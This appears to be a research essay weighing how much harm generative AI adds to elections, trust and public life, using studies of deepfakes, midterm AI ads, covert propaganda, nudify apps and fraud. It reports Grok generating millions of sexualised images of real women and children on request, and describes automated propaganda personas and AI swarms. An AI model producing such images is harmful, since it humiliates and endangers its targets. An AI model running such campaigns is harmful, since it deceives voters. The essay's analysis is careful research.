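Fact-checkers and journalists had prepared mainly for hostile, hidden deepfakes, but saw relatively few. Indian creators worried about defamation charges and about losing clients if anyone caught them deceiving the public. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of one company's voice-cloning software after it began charging a dollar a month, seemingly because being tied to a payment account made users slightly less anonymous.

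Creators could also persuade people without fooling them. One political consultant made a picture of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it came from AI. He said people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real.

Daepp and colleagues think the greater danger is that AI makes propaganda more efficient and harder to detect. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer would, which made it harder for fact-checkers to tell that a hashtag campaign was paid for. Researchers call this use of AI to vary messages AIPasta, after CopyPasta, the older practice of copying and pasting the same text. In an experiment that Daepp and colleagues cite, people were more likely to take AIPasta than CopyPasta for a genuine consensus.

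AI also helps operators work in languages they don't know well. Taiwanese fact-checkers used to spot foreign propaganda by errors in converting mainland China's simplified characters into Taiwan's traditional ones, and AI helps operators avoid those errors. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed suspicious accounts arguing on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in good English in the United States.

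The study disputes the claim that distribution limits well-funded campaigns, because they can hire influencers, buy posts from content farms (businesses that build online audiences and sell access to them) and message voters directly on encrypted apps. This is a good objection to the idea that platforms can stop these campaigns, but it does not show that reaching people has become cheap, since influencers and content farms still have to be paid.

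Interviews can show that people used AI and found it useful, but not how many voters saw the output or changed their minds. Most of the interviewees were experts or elites. In Taiwan, Daepp and colleagues did not interview anyone as a creator of propaganda, so their account of the operations there comes from the people trying to catch them.

### Slovakia in 2023 and Romania in 2024

The evidence that AI changed the result is weak in both of the European elections that people often cite as examples. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fabricated recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and the journalist quickly called it a fake, but Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the 48 hours before a vote,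 which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.9 per cent to 18.0, although exit polls had put Smer behind.

The gap between the exit polls and the result is poor evidence that the recording worked. Exit pollsters question people on election day, and by then voters had had two days to hear it. If it had turned them against Šimečka, the exit polls should have picked this up.

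To create the whole five-point gap, the recording would have had to move about 2.5 per cent of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, one of its main opponents. That is about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. A smaller effect is quite possible, but nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it. The timing fits Daepp and colleagues' finding that deceptive deepfakes appeared mainly in short periods when events were moving quickly or the media could not respond.

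In Romania, the far-right independent Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the planned run-off. The court mentioned the undisclosed use of artificial intelligence, along with other digital technologies, in its ruling, so the case became part of the debate about AI.

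The intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier were mostly about TikTok accounts and paid promotion rather than generative AI. They described some 25,000 accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and payments of 381,000 dollars in a month from one businessman's account to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him.

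Operators may have used AI to write some of the comments, but paid promotion and networks of fake accounts are older than chatbots. Anger about prices and about the two parties that had governed together also gave many Romanians their own reasons to vote for an outsider. Most of the documented manipulation therefore did not depend on generative AI, and there is no estimate of what AI added to it.

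### The American midterms of 2026

American campaigns became much less cautious about AI after 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, began counting ads made or altered with AI during the 2026 campaign. Its staff followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already monitoring. AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm, supplied estimates of spending on each ad.

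| Date in 2026 | AI-made advertisements found | Spending on them (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | 19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under 80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least 137 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The post-election total comes from the title of Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck credits the journalist Loreben Tuquero at Poynter but does not say who made the count.

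AI-made advertisements were still a small share of election advertising. In May they accounted for about 1 per cent of the nearly 2 billion dollars spent on congressional and governors' races. By late October, total spending had passed 7 billion dollars, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the 137 million dollars of AI-made advertisements counted earlier that month was a little under 2 per cent. TV Technology's *Study* reports that AdImpact had projected 11.6 billion dollars for the whole election cycle, of which 187 million dollars is 1.6 per cent. These shares are approximate because the totals may not cover exactly the same races and, as Wesleyan's researchers stress, they miss many uses of AI.

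Deck also reports that the 2026 figure was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which would put the earlier total below about 62,000 dollars. That is hard to believe, because *Politico* reported in July 2023 that a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president was spending at least a million dollars in Iowa on an advertisement that used an AI version of Donald Trump's voice. Spending rose steeply, but much of the 3,000-fold increase may come from incomplete counting in 2024.

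Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 per cent of the advertisements Wesleyan had found by September, and Democratic ones sponsored 11 per cent. The Republican share had reached 90 per cent by November, according to Deck. The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found that AI let Republicans show opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

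Some of the advertisements mixed truth and fabrication. PolitiFact examined clips in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seemed to read his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but he had never recorded himself reading them. An expert quoted by PolitiFact warned that candidates would have to spend more time answering false stories instead of getting their own message out. Local groups could afford such material too. The Express Tribune (2026) mentions three AI-made attacks on Virginia's governor by a county Republican committee.

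By September, 69 per cent of the advertisements Wesleyan had found carried no AI disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put the share at more than 70 per cent in October. The true share is probably higher, because Wesleyan's staff found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers.

Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some kind of law on AI in political advertising, but there was no federal rule (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026). In Texas, a bill requiring disclosure passed the state House but stalled in the Senate (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Two years after Oregon passed its law, officials there were still working out how to apply it. OPB (2026) describes their investigation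 of a congressional candidate, Jonathan Lockwood, over videos he posted during a primary he lost.

### Did the advertisements work?

No published study appears to have measured how AI-made advertisements affected votes in 2026. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in September that their effect on turnout was unclear. The election result did not settle the question, because Republicans, who paid for most of these advertisements and lost heavily, might have lost by more without them.

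Before the election, opinions differed on whether the advertisements worked. Strategists and experts quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* thought they did. The article also cites research in which people struggled to identify deepfakes and changed their opinions after seeing them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* warns of growing evidence that such advertisements can backfire on the candidates who use them, because Americans distrust AI. Both could be right, since viewers can hold an advertisement's use of AI against its sponsor only if they know about it.

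The estimate of 187 million dollars is also a poor guide to added harm, because it covers what sponsors spent on showing the advertisements, and most of them would have shown something else without AI. A group with a million dollars for attacks on a candidate could show an AI-made scene of the candidate hugging an unpopular politician, or a traditional advertisement with grainy photographs and an ominous voice. Both would reach the same viewers at the same price. The harm added by AI is only the difference between the two advertisements' effects on those viewers, which could be large if the false scene misleads them and close to nothing if they take it as a joke.

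A field experiment comparing the two versions could measure that difference, but a campaign that finds an advantage has little reason to publish it.

### AI in ordinary campaign material

Television advertisements are the most visible use of AI, but candidates also publish a lot of text and images online. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) looked for AI in websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates for American offices between 2023 and 2025. A commercial detector flagged 7.6 per cent of nearly 30,000 pieces of text, and one of OpenAI's models flagged 6.1 per cent of about 105,000 images.

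Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found one statement about AI on the campaign websites and none in a random sample of 505 posts with images that the model had flagged.

The level of AI use is uncertain. In a test on 340 images, half of them made with AI, the detection model missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. At that rate, it would have flagged about a tenth of the candidates' images even if none had come from AI, but it flagged only 6.1 per cent. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the candidates' genuine images, but many of those it flagged could still be genuine. AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House. This increase is better evidence than the level, since the same detectors covered every year.

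Incumbents' AI-use scores were about 20 per cent lower than challengers'. This would fit the idea that AI mainly helps campaigns with fewer staff, although differences in funding did not explain the gap. Republicans scored only about 5 per cent higher than Democrats, so the large partisan difference in the 2026 advertisements may reflect a preference for fabricated scenes more than a general willingness to use AI. However, the two studies cover different years and kinds of material.

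Across all offices, candidates in states with laws on AI in campaigns used about as much AI as candidates in other states. Federal candidates used slightly less where such a law existed, but Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this does not show that the laws caused the difference. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so they would not apply to a clear case of substitution such as a candidate having a chatbot write a page about road repairs.

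### Covert operations

In September 2023, DCWeekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site posing as an American news outlet, began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles. This allowed a rare comparison of the same operation before and after it adopted AI. Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. They also showed people articles from both periods, and the AI-assisted ones were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

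This is good evidence that the site published more, but it does not show how many more people the site reached. The site's best-known false story was that President Volodymyr Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts with American aid. The story started with a video on an obscure YouTube channel, and well-known people then repeated it. The BBC reported in December 2023 that it had come up in American politicians' debate over aid to Ukraine. The AI-written articles probably helped mainly by making the site look like a working newspaper when the false story appeared there.

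OpenAI publishes reports on covert operations that use its models. In August 2024 it closed accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had written articles and comments about the American election, and it found that most of the operation's social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. In October 2026 it reported on Iranian stories that had appeared in real news outlets. Publication in a real outlet is a more serious success, because the outlet already has readers who trust it. But propagandists placed stories in newspapers long before AI, and publication alone does not show how many people read or believed the stories.

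Operators can also avoid companies such as OpenAI by running small models on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor what they write. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four such models eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic supporter of the far right, and had them write 11,520 replies to real online discussions. One of the four models judged how well all of them, including itself, stayed in character. They did so consistently, and their replies became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik concludes that small groups could fully automate propaganda writing. He did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, or whether accounts posting them would survive on a real platform. He also suggests that the personas' unusual consistency could help investigators find them.

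Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 about "malicious AI swarms", in which many such personas would work together. Each account would keep its own identity and memory, and the group would learn which messages got a response and adjust. A swarm could join an online community, take part for months and then make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Olejnik, who read an earlier version of the argument, describes it as a conceptual model without measurements. The warning is plausible because each of these abilities exists separately, but it is a forecast, not evidence of what AI has done in an election.

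### Why missing evidence is weak evidence

Nobody has shown that generative AI decided an election between 2023 and 2026. How reassuring this is depends on how likely researchers would have been to notice if it had. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI-written comments moved some votes in an election, and a search then finds no such effect. The chance falls to about 9 per cent if the search would detect a real effect nine times in ten, but only to about 47 per cent if it would detect one just one time in ten.

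For text, the second case is closer to the truth. Lists of election deepfakes depend on journalists and fact-checkers, who are much more likely to notice a politician's fabricated voice than 50,000 unremarkable comments. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that *WIRED*'s collection may have many gaps, and a German Marshall Fund list that started earlier has 133 entries. OpenAI can find only the operations that use its own models. Investigators may also catch mainly careless operations, whose poor results may not be typical.

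To measure the effect of AI content, researchers would need to find both the content and similar voters who had not seen it, as DellaVigna and Kaplan did with the towns that lacked Fox News. When comments spread across a whole country, there is no such comparison group. Even the Facebook experiment of 2020, which had a comparison group, could have missed a two-point change in the margin between the candidates.

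Very large effects would be harder to miss. If AI could regularly move ten points of the vote in the last week of a campaign, pollsters would have seen sudden, unexplained swings in many countries, and there was no sign of them after the 2024 elections. This is strong evidence against the most dramatic predictions of that year, but much weaker evidence against an effect of half a point, which would be enough to decide a close election. It is also not evidence that such a small effect occurred, because a search unable to detect one would find nothing either way.

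## Which harms do vote counts miss?

Generative AI could leave every election result unchanged and still do serious harm. Vote counts miss the woman who decides not to stand for office because of a fake sexual image and the pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice. Sexual humiliation, false denials, distrust and fraud are older than generative AI, so estimating how much AI adds to each requires comparing it with its level without AI.

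### Sexual deepfakes of women in public life

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph, such as a campaign portrait, into a fake sexual image within seconds. Shultz writes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that many of these apps do not work on pictures of men. He cites a common estimate that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99 per cent of those depict women.

The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* found 35,239 mentions of 26 members on eleven deepfake pornography websites. Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared on these sites, compared with one in 386 men. A mention is not necessarily a separate image, so the number of members is more informative than the number of mentions.

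Shultz, who works for the same organisation, then searched two dozen deepfake sites for the names of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. He found dozens of the legislators, and gender was by far the strongest predictor of who appeared. Legislators were less likely to appear in countries that explicitly ban sexual deepfakes. This is a preliminary result from only eight countries, and countries with bans may differ in other ways. Neither study could find images that people share in private groups.

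There is less evidence on how many women such images have driven out of public life. Shultz writes that many targets have left but gives no count. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub partly withdrew. She wrote in 2018 that she had become more cautious about what she posted and had censored herself after someone put her face on a pornographic video that spread widely online. In a 2020 UNESCO survey, 30 per cent of women journalists said they had responded to online abuse by censoring themselves on social media. Abuse was therefore already silencing women before image generators were in general use, and nobody has measured how much deepfakes have added. Surveys of serving politicians and working journalists also miss the women who have left.

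### From manual editing to Grok

The growth in the number of images is much easier to establish. Each convincing Photoshop fake took skill and time, which limited how many people made them and how many victims they chose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Of the more than 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96 per cent targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers.

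From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked the public account of its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this took nine days.

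The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. About 65 per cent of the sample was sexualised. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample.

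These figures count images, not victims. Some people appear in many images, and some images may show invented people or people who had asked for images of themselves. Even so, if each image needed an hour of manual editing, producing 3 million in 11 days would take about 34,000 editors working eight hours a day.

X said on 9 January that it had restricted image editing to paying users, but The Star reports that others could still use it. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

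### Harm without persuasion

Making political forgeries easier to produce adds little harm if only the same few people believe them. But a sexual deepfake can humiliate or frighten its target even if every viewer knows it is fake. It can also do harm without reaching many people. For example, a local councillor may suffer even if only her colleagues and her children's classmates see it.

Substitution also explains little of the increase, because hardly any of the people who typed a request to Grok would otherwise have spent an hour editing a photograph or paid somebody to do it. Most of these images would probably not exist without AI, and many of the victims would not have had fake images made of them at all. Sexual deepfakes are therefore a strong candidate for a large harm added by AI, although the number of women they have silenced is unknown.

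Telling viewers that an image is fake may not fully protect the target's reputation. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Those told beforehand that the video was fake averaged 0.87, while those who saw a version with the confession obscured averaged −0.40. Participants knew nothing else about the official, so some may have treated the video as a clue to the story. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier experiments, describes a study in which a deepfake worsened viewers' attitudes towards a politician even though they did not find it credible.

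### The liar's dividend

Forgeries can also help people deny things they really said or did. A minister whose private remarks leak can call the recording a deepfake, and the claim sounds plausible because people know deepfakes exist. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend.

The minister's claim that the evidence is fake can leave some voters unsure what to believe, so they give the minister the benefit of the doubt. It can also give loyal supporters, who may care less about the evidence, a reason to rally against the opponents who supposedly forged it.

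*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal over a politician's offensive remark. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake, and others saw no reply. The table shows how much each kind of reply raised support for the politician in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' answers varied.

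| Scandal and reply | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, stressing that nobody knows what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, stressing that nobody knows what is true | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, blaming opponents | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of participants opposed a politician who did not reply to a scandal reported in text, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician falsely claimed the report was fake. Even voters from the other party became more supportive. But most politicians gained nothing by disputing a video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes were expected to discredit.

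Little of this dividend therefore came from AI. Anyone can call a written report false, and politicians did so long before deepfakes. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said some photographs of police violence in Catalonia were fake. The same year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of his own offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In another of the experiments, calling a text story misinformation gained more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a plain denial.

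The video results may be out of date, because the experiments ended in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing fake. A case from Sudan shows how public expectations of the technology can matter. In a leaked recording, the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressed contentious views on the 2018 revolution. In July 2023 Ardol said that AI had produced the recording, but investigators found it authentic.

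*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement. Ninety-one per cent distrusted the statement and 2 per cent accepted it. The commenters do not represent the Sudanese public, and many already disliked Ardol. But their most common objection was that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. That objection was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

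Good verification can reduce the benefit a politician gets from falsely claiming that real evidence is fake. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim appeared to remove the gain in support, though that gain was only borderline significant. But fact-checkers need time and access to the original recording, so their verdict may come too late if the politician needs only a few days of doubt.

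### Useful caution and indiscriminate doubt

Suspicion can do damage even when nobody is lying. In January 2019 soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup, partly because of claims that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake. Suspicion is useful when it leads people to reject more false material while still accepting what is true, but it does harm when they reject true material as well.

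Suppose a person sees 90 true stories and ten false ones, and a warning lowers the chance of believing any story by 10 percentage points. The person rejects one more false story, but also nine more true ones. Since most news is true, a warning that does not help people tell true from false makes them reject far more true stories than false ones.

Some warnings about deepfakes have led people to doubt genuine video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed Americans a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. Without a warning, 24 per cent thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35 per cent when a general warning about deepfakes appeared above it. The warning also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points,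 so it left some people with a false belief about a real politician.

In a second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues tested the warning with a real and a deepfake video of an actor playing a politician. It made participants more suspicious of both videos and did not help them tell the two apart. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result among 897 Canadians in *Echoes of Doubt*. Those who watched short videos about what generative AI can do called more news false, but became no better at telling true stories from false ones.

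Clark and Lewandowsky's results are more encouraging. In one of their experiments, a general warning lowered the official's guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73 among people who saw the deepfake, and from 2.18 to 1.49 among those who saw a real version. The warning had about twice as much effect on ratings of the fake, a response closer to useful caution. But each group had only about 40 people, and the warning did not make them more likely to say either video was fake.

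Many people already suspect that real pictures are AI-generated, even without being warned. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images, half of them made with AI. They recognised 82 per cent of the AI images but mistook 36 per cent of the real photographs for AI, especially those that conflicted with their politics. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, asked British adults whether the picture beside a news article came from AI. Forty-seven per cent said yes when it was a genuine photograph, about the same as for an unlabelled AI copy. Crediting the photographer's agency lowered this figure only to 43 per cent. The question probably prompted some suspicion, since participants had to answer yes or no.

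Doubt about images does not necessarily make people abandon the news. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to give some of its readers a quiz on spotting AI-made pictures and others a quiz about current affairs. People who took the AI quiz got only 28 per cent of the answers right, and their trust in every news source, including the *Süddeutsche*, fell slightly. Yet they visited its website 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions within five months.

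Campante and colleagues think that a reliable newspaper becomes more valuable when everything else looks less reliable. This may hold mainly for people who already trust a newspaper, because others have nowhere obvious to turn, and nearly all these readers were subscribers. The quiz's effect on people's worries may also be short-lived. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no effect on concern about misinformation.

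These experiments measured reactions over minutes or months, and none can show how much AI has lowered trust across a country. Trust in news had been falling in many places since 2015, well before the current image generators appeared. Warnings about AI also cause some of the added doubt, so a journalist who exaggerates the danger of deepfakes can contribute to the harm.

### Fraud with familiar voices and faces

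Fraud is the only one of these harms with official figures for money lost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first reported AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. Scammers used cloned voices, false identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives.

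SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives total reported losses of 20.877 billion dollars, so the 893 million dollars lost in AI-related complaints was about 4 per cent of the total. The average AI-related complaint involved about 40,000 dollars, twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up 632 million dollars of the AI-related losses. A scammer might fake a video of a famous politician recommending a trading website. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost 352 million dollars of the 893 million.

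The total also covers imitations of relatives, fake profiles and forged documents, so it does not show how much came from imitating public figures. Impersonating officials was already profitable without AI. The complaint centre (IC3) puts losses to government impersonation by all methods at $797.9 million.

SecureWorld calls the 893 million dollars "a floor, not a ceiling", because many victims never realise that a voice or face was artificial. That is a fair description of losses from fraud involving AI, but the losses that AI added could be smaller, because a caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble could fool some grandparents without a cloned voice. If half of the recorded losses would have occurred anyway, AI added about 450 million dollars. If AI was also involved in three times as much fraud as victims noticed, it added about 1.3 billion dollars, or 6 per cent of all reported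 losses.

Older methods still seem to account for most online fraud. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports that total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26 per cent, in a year. Even if all the recorded AI losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise.

### Comparison with lawsuits

SLAPPs, the lawsuits that powerful people use to silence critics, also do harm that vote counts miss. The table sets them beside sexual deepfakes, false claims that real material is fake, and fraud. The numbers are not directly comparable because some are counts of lawsuits and others are counts of images or complaints.

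| | SLAPPs | Sexual deepfakes | False claims of fakery | AI-related fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Journalists, activists and small outlets | Women and girls, in public life or not | People with genuine evidence | The general public, often older people |
| Known scale | 167 suits in Europe in 2024 | About 3 million sexualised Grok images in 11 days | No reliable count | 22,364 American complaints in 2025 |
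| Duration | Often years, until the case ends | As long as copies circulate | Until someone verifies the evidence | Until the victim recovers the money, if ever |
| Main remedies | Early dismissal and costs orders | Removal and criminal penalties | Original recordings and fact-checks | Fast reporting and stopped payments |

Sexual deepfakes resemble SLAPPs most closely, since both can make a critic give up. Deepfakes almost certainly reach more people, though each SLAPP may do more to stop a particular investigation. A journalist can usually end a lawsuit by withdrawing her article, though the public then loses access to it. Withdrawing the article won't stop a fake image from circulating, and she may not know who made the image. The two can also reinforce each other, because a woman who is already paying a lawyer to defend her reporting has less money and energy to pursue an anonymous forger.

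Remedies for sexual deepfakes mostly come after the damage. The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and Britain has moved to criminalise making and sharing them. Shultz points out that deleted images can reappear elsewhere within hours. He wants app stores, web hosts and advertising networks to stop supporting the tools that make them. His organisation helped find thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudify apps. The people who bought the advertisements had entered false or unverifiable names in the fields that European law requires.

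Access to a remedy also depends on who the victim is. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) reports that most of the images of members of Congress disappeared soon after the researchers told the members about them. A freelance reporter has no staff to find such images and press websites to remove them, and may learn of them only when a source or a relative sends her a link.

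## How should added harm be weighed against a large baseline?

Legislators, regulators and campaigners have too little time and money to fight all of these harms at once. Some researchers think alarm about AI is taking too much of both.

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, and Sacha Altay, who studies misinformation at the University of Zurich, make this case most fully in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool, that AI cannot increase the attention people have for politics, and that older practices threaten elections more than AI does. They conclude that focusing on AI diverts effort from those older threats.

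### The argument against alarm

Decades of research support the first premise. A review of commercial advertising between 1940 and 2004 found that spending 1 per cent more on a brand's advertisements typically raised its sales by about 0.1 per cent. Fact-checks correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about candidates. In experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at spotting false news and tended to doubt true news too much.

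Simon and Altay accept that chatbots have changed opinions in experiments, but they question whether people would talk to them the same way without being paid. They also doubt that people who become attached to a chatbot will adopt its politics, since even romantic partners seldom change each other's politics. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so there is little to change, whereas few people choose a chatbot for its politics.

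The second premise is that a message has no effect unless someone notices it. Simon and Altay cite a study of 2 million Indian WhatsApp messages, in which fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that went viral contained AI-made content. They add that people judge a video largely by who shares it, so a blurred clip from the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger. This argument is strong for forged posts but weaker for chatbots, which people open by choice. It does not apply to a legal threat, or to a fake sexual image sent to the victim's colleagues.

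For the third premise, Simon and Altay list unfair electoral systems, purges of voter rolls, gerrymandering, harsh libel laws and the takeover of news organisations. They write that voting restrictions and manipulation of how elections are run probably outweigh both the present and future risks of generative AI. The evidence on redistricting and television supports the claim about present risks. The claim about future risks is a forecast, and the three works they cite for it date from 2015 to 2018, too early to compare these threats with modern chatbots.

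The conclusion about diverted effort has the least direct evidence. Simon and Altay think that the focus on elections has drawn attention away from other abuses of AI, such as fake nude images of women, and could lead governments to pass broad rules that restrict legitimate speech. This focus could also make voters distrust honest results. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily said that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem", in remarks reported by Harvard's Ash Center. The Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* made a similar argument in 2024 and noted that many of that year's most influential images showed real events.

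Nobody has measured what legislators and campaigners would have done with the time they spent on AI. More than half of American states have laws on AI in political advertising, and more than half have laws against SLAPPs, so passing one kind has not kept states from passing the other. Simon and Altay themselves say that overreacting may, on average, do less harm than underreacting.

They also limit their argument to broadly democratic countries. In autocracies, they write, rulers decide the outcome mainly through censorship, surveillance and violence, so AI need not make a difference, although it may strengthen those tools. This leaves the countries in between, where elections are real but one side controls most of the media. Russia was in something like that position in 1999, when a single independent channel made a large difference.

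### The opposing case and the expert survey

The strongest argument for concern is that someone could gain control of the AI systems people consult. Chen and colleagues warn that as people come to treat AI as an authority on politics, whoever controls it could run persuasion campaigns quickly and on a large scale. They would not have to compete for attention, because users would already be asking the AI questions. Simon and Altay cannot rule this out when the AI company itself is behind the campaign, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that a public and legal backlash would follow. That reply depends on the courts and the press being outside the control of whoever controls the AI.

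Many specialists share the concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In up to three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years, including the chance that each would end in catastrophe. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

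| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0 per cent (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 per cent (8.9–18.1) |

The experts rated both risks among the five most severe. They thought practical, cost-effective countermeasures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power to 11 per cent.

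The false information in the table is the kind that AI produces by accident. The survey treated deliberate disinformation as a separate risk. That risk did not make the top five for severity, but 22 per cent of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns. Small changes in the scores could reorder the top five, because only 0.05 points on the five-point scale separated the first risk from the fifth.

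These ratings show what informed people consider plausible, not measured frequencies. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, some had nominated themselves, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. Simon and Altay describe a group of experts who followed AI in the 2024 elections and all admitted afterwards that they had expected it to matter more.

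The survey also has no baseline without AI. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm AI would do with and without countermeasures, so an expert could rate the harm from false information as high while believing that people would have spread most of it anyway. The ratings therefore cannot settle the dispute with Simon and Altay, who are discussing how much harm AI adds.

### Where marginal reasoning can mislead

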